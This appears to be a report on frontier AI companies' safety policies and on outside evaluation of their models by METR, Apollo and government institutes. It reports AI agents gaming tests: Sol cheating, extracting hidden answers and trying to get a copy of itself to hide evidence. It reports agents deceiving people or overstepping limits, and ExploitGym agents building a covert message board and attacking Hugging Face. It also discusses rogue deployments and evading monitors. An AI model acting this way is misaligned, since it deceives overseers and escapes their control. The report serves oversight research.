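| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy | 1 | – |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework | 2 | – |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework | 3 | – |
| 21 May 2024 | Companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit | 3 | 16 |
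| December 2025 | METR updates its comparison | 12 | 20 |

At the Seoul summit, hosted by South Korea and Britain, the signatories promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) recorded that only three had a detailed policy at the time of the Seoul summit. Of the twenty companies that had signed by late 2025, six had not published a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

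The idea became somewhat weaker as more companies adopted it. In the December 2025 version of its comparison, METR found that all twelve policies included safeguards for released models and a plan for updating the policy. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and only eight gave conditions for halting development, which usually costs a company more. Cohere's framework dealt largely with malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs. METR counted whether an element was present, so a vague sentence could count the same as a strict rule.

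Companies also copied from each other. In footnotes to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI credited Anthropic's policy as a parallel for two of its internal reports and Meta's for some of its criteria. The footnotes of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* link to METR's comparison, a British government paper and both rivals' policies. By this stage, a researcher who improved one company's policy could influence the other companies without meeting them.

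### One threshold worked through

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has a threshold for automated research, which matters because AI that speeds up AI research could bring every other dangerous capability sooner. Anthropic will treat the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI capabilities improve at double the normal rate, probably because of automation.

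Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year, for a combined ninefold gain. These gains multiply each year, so to double the rate the company would need an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a single year, rather than an 18-fold one.

To meet the threshold, the pace of progress must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help, over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, explains much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration. In July, Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not be met if AI made research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but other factors slowed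 it enough to keep the overall pace level.

Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which had access to the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

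On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its planned share sale that it had judged the threshold met. It based this judgment on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The filing did not specify which future models Anthropic meant or how much acceleration it expected, so outsiders could not check the forecast. Using forecasts does have an advantage, because by the time a speed-up shows in test results, the research behind it is already done.

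Anthropic's plan for this point includes keeping central logs of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also includes ambitious security research, systematic checks on how its models behave, and risk reports that an outside party reviews. The company must delay development only in limited circumstances. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparably capable model, but cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Another is when every competitor that will soon have such a model can make that argument, and Anthropic's protections fall short of theirs. The first looks unlikely because OpenAI and Google are competing closely, and Anthropic has not announced that the second applies. It may still choose to pause, and told investors that it was evaluating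 the implications.

OpenAI's 2025 framework sets its threshold for AI self-improvement well above Anthropic's and requires more of the company once it is crossed. The threshold, called "Critical", is reached when there is a superhuman AI researcher, or when a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and that pace is sustained for several months. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

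### Standing places to meet

Two bodies give companies a regular place to discuss such practices. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI in September 2016. It grew to about a hundred members, including universities, news organisations and campaign groups. It has produced a public database of AI incidents, guidelines on synthetic media and, in October 2023, guidance on deploying large general-purpose models safely.

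Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from the partnership in October 2020. It had not found that membership changed the companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. It also saw a shrinking role for civil society in the partnership and wanted a ban on facial recognition technology that enables mass surveillance, a position the partnership did not share. Baidu, the only Chinese member, had left a few months earlier, reportedly over the cost of membership, so we can learn little about influence from its exit. We can learn more from Access Now's complaint because it was based on the group's experience as a member. A group that wants a ban has little reason to stay in a body that needs the agreement of companies that might sell the product.

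Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Its members are companies, so outside researchers take part mainly through workshops, joint work and grants from an associated AI safety fund of more than $10 million. The forum publishes technical reports, including one on the components of frontier safety policies, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats.

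The forum's work is easier to trace than the partnership's. Google DeepMind links to the forum's technical reports, and OpenAI names the forum as a source of feedback on which risks to track. Neither company identifies a threshold or safeguard that it changed as a result. Members may well be persuading each other in private, but outsiders see only the agreed documents, not the drafts that might show a member changing its position.

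### How firm promises became conditional

Some revisions made the policies stricter. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a set of earlier warning levels and raised its security standard for misuse risks, as Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes. But revisions mostly weakened the promises to hold models back.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised the framework it had first published in 2023. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable safeguards, having previously ruled out anything above "medium risk". The old limit already applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so the change was smaller than it sounds. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework, saying it did not fit the new definition of severe harm, and left it to usage rules and investigations of misuse.

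In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI gave itself permission to weaken its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable ones. It promised to do so only after confirming that the risks had really changed, and only if it judged that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It also promised to announce the change and to stay more protective than the rival. One critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the new structure more sensible and praised its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it said the framework didn't commit OpenAI to much, because it stated no level of assurance that the safeguards had to meet.

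Anthropic loosened a smaller promise first. In 2023 it had organised its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, and promised to define level 4 before it reached level 3. It dropped that promise in March 2025, explaining that thresholds do not come in neat groups. In May it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under level 3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that level 4 was still not fully defined. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated. Anthropic had recorded the change in its documents but did not flag it in the main version history, which was poor accountability by the standard ARC Evals had set, even if the new arrangement was reasonable.

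On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had still included that promise in May 2025. Under the original version, the company might have had to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted by PC Gamer. Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic planned to do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and the company would not commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

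Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial had not settled the matter, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. Governments had acted slowly. Some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, since a RAND report had called the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible". And if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeats an executive's remark to TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

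The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. In the second part of his *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he called the new document a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic could change it at any time and so outsiders had to trust the company. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) had already argued in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that governments, academics and civil society should help set and oversee companies' thresholds, because everyone bears the risk.

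ARC Evals' 2023 proposal had already addressed the problem of competitors. It allowed a company to continue if others' recklessness posed an unacceptable risk and the company had tried every other way to prevent it, including lobbying intensively for regulation. The company would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic kept part of this. If it relies heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous, it must analyse the competition in its risk report and get approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. But Anthropic changed its general rule, while acknowledging that the emergency for which ARC Evals had proposed an exception had not yet arisen.

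Its argument about competition is still serious, and a promise that a company expects to break does little good. In exchange, Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months and must seek outside review in some cases. It also sets public goals. In October, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) recorded that the company had met one of them, on finding ways around its own safeguards, almost three months early. The public now learns more about the risks Anthropic takes but has less assurance that the company will refuse to take them.

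In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's framework prescribes a full halt for Critical models, and this pause was only partial, but the assessment was preliminary. The company then announced that it was rewriting the framework. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* also reported a two-week pause in one kind of training and a hold on the largest planned run of it. In the autumn, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

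So a company with a loosely worded policy did delay a product, at a real cost, after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI attributes the stricter rules both to that incident and to a wider tightening. In late November it called on all leading developers to prove that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each new capability threshold, so that careful companies would not lose out commercially. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* describes the proposal, which resembles what ARC Evals had asked of individual companies three years earlier.

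### How much the outsiders caused

Outsiders probably influenced the form of these policies more than any other aspect. Anthropic credits ARC Evals directly and had little to gain by exaggerating the group's contribution. Without ARC Evals, Anthropic would very likely still have published some safety plan in 2023, because its own staff were working on dangerous-capability tests and governments were asking companies about their plans. But it might not have tied a pause to measured capabilities, or done so that September.

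The case that ARC Evals caused companies to adopt safety policies is weaker for the later adopters. OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff co-wrote the May 2023 paper, and both companies could see what Anthropic had done. Most of the others published policies only after promising governments at Seoul that they would. ARC Evals made that promise easier to write, since there were already three examples to generalise from, but it lacked the power to bring sixteen companies together. California, New York and the EU have since drawn on the same policies for their laws, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes.

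The policies also changed what at least one company did. Anthropic reports that it developed better classifiers (programs that block dangerous requests and answers) because it had to meet the level 3 standard, and that it put the full set of protections into use in May 2025. This is the company's own account, but Anthropic admits in the same post that other parts of its plan failed. It had commercial and legal reasons to block help with weapons anyway, so the policy may mainly have led it to do the work sooner and more thoroughly.

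Outsiders had much less control over how the companies later revised their policies. ARC Evals specialised in testing whether an AI agent could acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to obstacles without human help. Anthropic's first policy included a threshold for this ability, which was the part of the policy most clearly traceable to ARC Evals. Thirteen months later, in October 2024, Anthropic decided that the ability, at the level it had first considered, did not require level 3 safeguards, and turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" for further study. OpenAI moved the same risk to a research category in 2025. The companies may have been right about the danger.

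After Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, readers told the company that its definition of doubled progress was ambiguous and that they couldn't tell whether it could still pause when the policy did not require it to. Anthropic (2026) clarified both points on 2 April, within six weeks, but did not restore its promise to pause.

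## Testing and review by outside evaluators

A frontier safety policy has an effect only once the company decides, mostly based on its own tests, that a model has reached one of the policy's thresholds. Since the launch of GPT-4 in 2023, outside evaluators have checked some of the evidence by testing a model or reviewing what the company has written about it. How much they can check depends on the terms they agree with the company.

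### From invitation to publication

A company first chooses which outside evaluators to invite, if any. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked companies how outsiders had tested a recent model before its release. xAI said it had commissioned no outside tests for dangerous capabilities. Zhipu AI, a Chinese company, said it had, but explained only that it intended to share the model with organisations it preferred not to name. OpenAI named five testers of its o3 model: the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, which tested the model's hacking skills.

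Evaluators sign a confidentiality agreement, which affects how they work and what they say long after the test. METR (2026) gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers on that evaluation see the model's answers. New staff practise handling awkward questions in mock interviews. They learn not to confirm even that METR lacks access to a model, because a few such denials would reveal which models it does have. They may point out that a company's published policy lacks something METR recommends, but outside official statements they should not say that no company has a system close to having a particular ability. These habits make it easier for a company to trust METR with secrets, but they also mean that a researcher who is alarmed by an unreleased model can't simply tell people about it.

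Next, the company decides how much access to give the evaluators. Many tests need only an ordinary interface that lets the evaluators' software send requests to the model and receive its answers. Other tests need deeper access.

| Access | What an evaluator can learn | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface with the public safeguards on | What a customer could get the model to do | Whether a refusal reflects a safeguard or a lack of ability |
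| A version without safeguards | What the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards or stole the weights | Why the model succeeds, fails or misbehaves |
| The model's reasoning text | Whether the model noticed the test, planned to cheat or held back | Whether training has made the text misleading |
| Internal documents, incident records and staff | How the company trained the model, how it uses and monitors it, and what has gone wrong | Whatever the company leaves out |

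A company can remove the safeguards by switching off the filters, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers, or by supplying a "helpful-only" model, which it has trained to answer any request. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it gave outside evaluators of o3 both kinds of access. For GPT-5, OpenAI says that biology specialists tried their own scenarios on a helpful-only model and judged how much its advice would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves.

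Apollo's test of GPT-5.5 shows why the reasoning text matters. Apollo tested whether the model would deliberately do badly in a scenario where a high score might lead the developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. It did not. But OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that the reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment in 52% of these samples, and in none of the comparison samples. The model might therefore have behaved well because it recognised the test, which someone who saw only the answers would have had no reason to suspect.

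Evaluators also need enough time and computing power. For o3, OpenAI reported that the longest continuous access it gave an outside evaluator was more than two weeks, with higher usage limits than ordinary customers get. A low limit can make a model look safer than it is. When the British institute raised the budget in a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at 100 million.

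After the tests, the evaluators write up their results and the company reviews the draft. OpenAI has a right to approve publication, but the contract excerpts it published in November 2025 contain some exceptions. One excerpt lifts confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and exempts non-commercial research on publicly available versions. A summary may also appear in the company's system card. OpenAI shows evaluators the summary beforehand but has the final say on the wording. The excerpts do not oblige OpenAI to act on a finding or reply to it.

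### GPT-5.6 Sol

METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 with most of the kinds of access listed in the table. OpenAI supplied the final version of the model, a "railfree" version, and the raw reasoning text. It also supplied a guide to setting up Codex, its coding agent, and updated answers to a questionnaire that METR had used earlier in the year. When METR's predecessor tested GPT-4 in 2023, it did not have access to the version that OpenAI released.

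METR wanted to estimate Sol's "time horizon", the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. However, Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. As a result, the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating.

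| How METR counted attempts to cheat | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out altogether | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The middle interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years, and METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had given it. The outside test was therefore inconclusive on one of the most important questions in OpenAI's framework. METR's conclusion may well be right, but it is less independent than the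 phrase "external evaluation" suggests, because METR had to rely partly on OpenAI's own numbers.

OpenAI's model Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and OpenAI had recorded internal incidents in which Sol tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported these incidents, because it thought a company that catches fairly obvious misconduct would probably also catch a model that was systematically seeking power. METR gave some of the credit to OpenAI's decision not to train Sol on the content of its reasoning, since such training would have given Sol a reason to hide its intentions there.

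This argument gets weaker as models improve. If the next model misbehaves less in tests, it may be better behaved or better at avoiding detection, so a clean result could be harder to interpret than Sol's messy one. METR wrote that a traditional test before release cannot distinguish the two possibilities, because that would take deep access to the company's internal systems.

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post before publication. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the teams would check only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. METR could also freely publish anything based only on public information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

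This was close to the arrangement OpenAI had described the previous November. The contract language it published then does not limit its approval to checks for confidentiality and accuracy. In practice, its review has been fairly light, as far as outsiders can tell. After METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR listed the material METR had removed: details about a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR had sent the company. He wrote that none of this affected the conclusions. Such a list is reassuring about published reports, but it doesn't show whether an evaluator softened a draft in advance or whether a company has ever blocked a report entirely.

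OpenAI's May 2026 guidance aims to make results interpretable. It sensibly recommends that evaluators specify what claim they are testing, which version and tools they used, how much computing they allowed, and how they looked for cheating and deliberate underperformance. It cites METR's test of GPT-5.4, whose time horizon fell from roughly 13 hours to about 6 when human reviewers disqualified the successes that came from cheating. But the guidance does not recommend that evaluators disclose whether the company could have stopped publication. METR chose to include that information in the Sol report. Readers need it as much as the computing budget, since both affect which results reach the public.

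### Reviewing a company's own risk report

An evaluator can also examine the company's argument that its models are safe. This review can cover things that no test of the model would reveal, such as how the company trained it. However, the reviewer starts with evidence the company has selected.

Anthropic tried outside review in the summer of 2025 with a report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In it, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of "sabotage", meaning harmful actions that a model takes by itself and that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how the two organisations worked together. METR received a draft on 20 August and published its review on 28 October. In between, it saw the unredacted report, a critique by an internal Anthropic team, samples from the company's alignment tests, and the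 evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 fell below a threshold for autonomy. It also got permission to ask Apollo about Apollo's tests of an early version of the model.

METR sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, including that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant capability. Anthropic first indicated that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning text. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Such pressure is a concern because a model penalised for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out of its reasoning while still having them.

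The episode is good evidence that METR influenced Anthropic, at least in what it wrote in a document. Anthropic had already given its answer and looked again because METR asked. METR's list shrank from six significant problems to three and from 17 minor ones to nine, even though METR added some new problems during the review.

METR also disclosed what it could not check. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much its effective computing power had grown between models, which helps to show whether experience with earlier models is still a good guide. METR had planned to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers to the checklist, in case those answers were misleading, but had interviewed only one by publication. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers. METR relied on Anthropic's statement that staff had not reported any relevant breaches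 of the safety policy.

METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its main reservation was that Opus 4 might follow misaligned impulses without stating them in its reasoning. Anthropic had the right to review METR's text before publication and made no changes. METR also judged that the passages Anthropic had removed from its own report were small and justified.

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed, and suspected there might be more.

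METR was much more critical in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 could not dangerously automate research. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had become too easy for its models, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 45%.

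Five of the 16 employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. But according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR published one review of the report as it stood and another that assumed Anthropic would correct the statement, so readers could see what the criticism was expected to change.

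METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion based on the original report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because nobody had credibly reported the model automating a whole field of research. Without that additional evidence, METR would have asked for much more information and might have classed some of the problems as critical. Opus 4.6 had been public for months by the time METR accepted the conclusion, and the March review had also relied on the model's weeks of public use without incident. Such evidence is sensible for judging a model already in use, but it isn't available when a company must decide whether to release one.

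Anthropic could redact sensitive details from the May review or veto its publication, but did neither. It had allowed METR to mention publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions only. Reviews are still largely at the company's discretion. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an outside review of the August report but had not used it, although METR did review one section.

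### More access and more redactions

METR's deepest study of a single company ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR used data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the main finding, that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though this estimate was also very uncertain.

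METR's independent judgment was useful in assessing how much AI speeds up work at Anthropic. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees had estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. METR could also include unreleased models, which raised its estimate of the speedup above the 1.7 times that Anthropic had published with a recent model.

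Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which matters for judging whether the acceleration will continue. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had "redacted a lot". In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, increasing the risk METR was studying.

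That is a reasonable argument, and METR had complete freedom to reach its own conclusions. But the evidence was hard to interpret even for those who saw it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreements within METR's own team. Other experts would want to examine the data themselves, but they could not. One remedy would be to show the unredacted report to a second group under the same confidentiality terms, which would reduce reliance on a single organisation's judgment, though it would not inform the public directly. McCandlish said the project had begun well before Anthropic promised to let embedded evaluators into the company, and that it was separate from that plan.

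### The Frontier Risk Report

Tests before a release don't cover the period when a company is already using a model internally. METR therefore organised a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covering 16 February to 16 March 2026, and published the results in May as the Frontier Risk Report. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw reasoning. Each also shared information about what these models could do, how staff used and monitored AI agents, and how fast the technology was improving.

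METR examined whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs by itself without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. It ran benchmarks and eight open-ended challenge tasks, collected records of misbehaviour from the companies, and considered what safeguards an agent would face.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that the agents it assessed plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not make one highly robust. They could not have hidden a sizeable one from an active investigation or kept it running against a serious effort to shut it down. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent had done something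 egregious to gain long-term power. It expected the danger to grow substantially within months.

METR wrote a private report for each company, asked which non-public facts it could disclose, and then wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits in response, to correct or add information. This process gave METR more independence, but its next major evaluation, the Sol evaluation a month later, was again subject to OpenAI's approval.

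In a footnote, METR explained how its need for good relations with the companies had affected the work. Any company could leave the pilot without explanation until it approved the use of its non-public information, and METR would not reveal that it had left. A company with embarrassing results has the most reason to leave, so this option could make the industry look better than it is. The four named companies stayed, but readers cannot tell whether any others left. The option probably helped persuade companies to join a pilot with no established rules. There is less reason to offer it again once companies have seen how the process works.

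The companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a decision it described as subjective. It said it had otherwise left out nothing important to those conclusions, but some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It listed these omissions among the effects of its dependence on the companies, which suggests that it might have included some of the claims in a report on companies it did not depend on, although any careful author would drop a criticism they could not defend. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Such comparisons would be very useful to a regulator or a large customer, and would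 give the company that came last a strong reason to improve.

METR deserves credit for these admissions, and the footnote makes its report more believable. METR stood by its conclusions. The omissions it describes would mostly make companies look better, so they give little reason to doubt the finding that small rogue deployments were plausible. They give more reason to doubt the reassuring half of the conclusion.

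### Agreements with government institutes

OpenAI and Anthropic made the first testing agreements with the US government in August 2024, MeriTalk reports. The agreements were voluntary and covered models before and after release. Britain's AI Safety Institute had already worked with Anthropic before the release of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

That November the two institutes published their first joint evaluation, of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model completed 90% of the hacking tasks meant for non-experts but only 36% of those at apprentice level. It did worse than human experts on questions about biological research, though it beat them in some cases when it could use specialised software. The testers also got it to give answers that its safeguards should have blocked. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* quotes Anthropic's thanks for the test but describes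 no resulting change to the model.

Governments can contribute knowledge that non-profits lack. Anthropic's Michael Sellitto told FedScoop that much of the expertise on national security threats naturally sits within government. The American agreements now allow more use of that expertise. The centre renegotiated the first two to reflect the Trump administration's priorities and added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST announced that the agreements allow tests in classified settings and that evaluators from across government may take part. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* described the five companies as all the major American frontier labs, though the list left out Meta. The article also noted that the centre had no permanent legal standing, so a future administration could close it without a vote in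 Congress.

In June 2026, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out a new executive order. They also told it to take down the announcement of its May agreements, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story published by Hindustan Times. The centre continued to test models internally. OpenAI was among the companies that urged officials to preserve the centre's powers.

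By November the White House had also asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its own offices, two former officials told the Associated Press. Critics feared the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others hoped closer ties would bring the centre more money and prominence. The administration also refused to hand over key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

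Government testing therefore also has a problem with publication approval, though in this case it is officials who can withhold the results. Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how a model helps with a weapon could be dangerous. But the centre had previously published assessments without revealing such details.

### Effects on releases

METR's evaluation of Sol, its reviews of Anthropic's reports from October 2025 to May 2026, and OpenAI's November 2025 account of outside testing contain no example of an outside finding that delayed, restricted or stopped a release. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in the autumn of 2026, but it attributed the delay to its own safety standards. The documented effects of outside testing and review are changes to methods and documents, such as the revised experiment for gpt-oss and the corrected account of how Anthropic trained Opus 4.

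METR's reviews of Opus 4.6 appeared after customers had been using the model for weeks or months, too late to affect its launch. The published reviews were also mostly favourable. METR concluded that Sol was below the Critical threshold and that Anthropic's models posed very little risk, so neither Anthropic nor Sol's developer had a strong reason to hold a model back.

Some changes may also be secret. If a government tester finds a way past a safeguard and the company repairs it before launch, neither has to tell the public. The British institute's specialists found an attack on GPT-5.5 that worked across the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had given them. In its May guidance, OpenAI presents this as a lesson in how to test safeguards and does not mention whether it fixed the weakness before release. The lack of public cases is therefore only weak evidence that outside tests never change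 a launch. Companies could settle the question with fairly little effort by publishing how they responded to each outside finding and whether the release date moved. For gpt-oss, OpenAI published how it responded to each finding.

The autumn study of Anthropic came closest to influencing a major decision. When it was published on 5 November, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Five days later, Anthropic disclosed that it judged the threshold met. METR may have hastened that judgment or made it harder to avoid. But McCandlish had said on the day of publication that Anthropic was preparing its own analysis of where it stood. The company based its decision on forecasts about future models, and the decision did not stop a release.

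## Outside evaluators working inside companies

Most outside testers never enter the company whose model they test. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company temporarily and can use some of its internal systems. The first major public test of this practice came after a security incident.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In the second week of July, OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw, although the benchmark's designers estimate that this is impossible for 30 to 40% of the programs. Agents with impossible exercises looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents joined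 this improvised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

Roughly 95% of the attackers were copies of one research prototype. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company never intended to release the prototype, so outside evaluators who test models only before release would not have seen it.

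OpenAI let in three researchers: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. They planned to stay for two days at the end of July but came back twice in August, spending six days there in total. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They also received the more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, along with transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning text.

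The return visits greatly improved the evidence because the researchers could look for gaps and ask for more transcripts, which is hard for an evaluator who receives one batch of files by email. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. That search would tend to miss agents that had used the board for something else. After the researchers pointed out that the collection might be incomplete, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had accessed the main board. The researchers then traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them, and estimated that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity.

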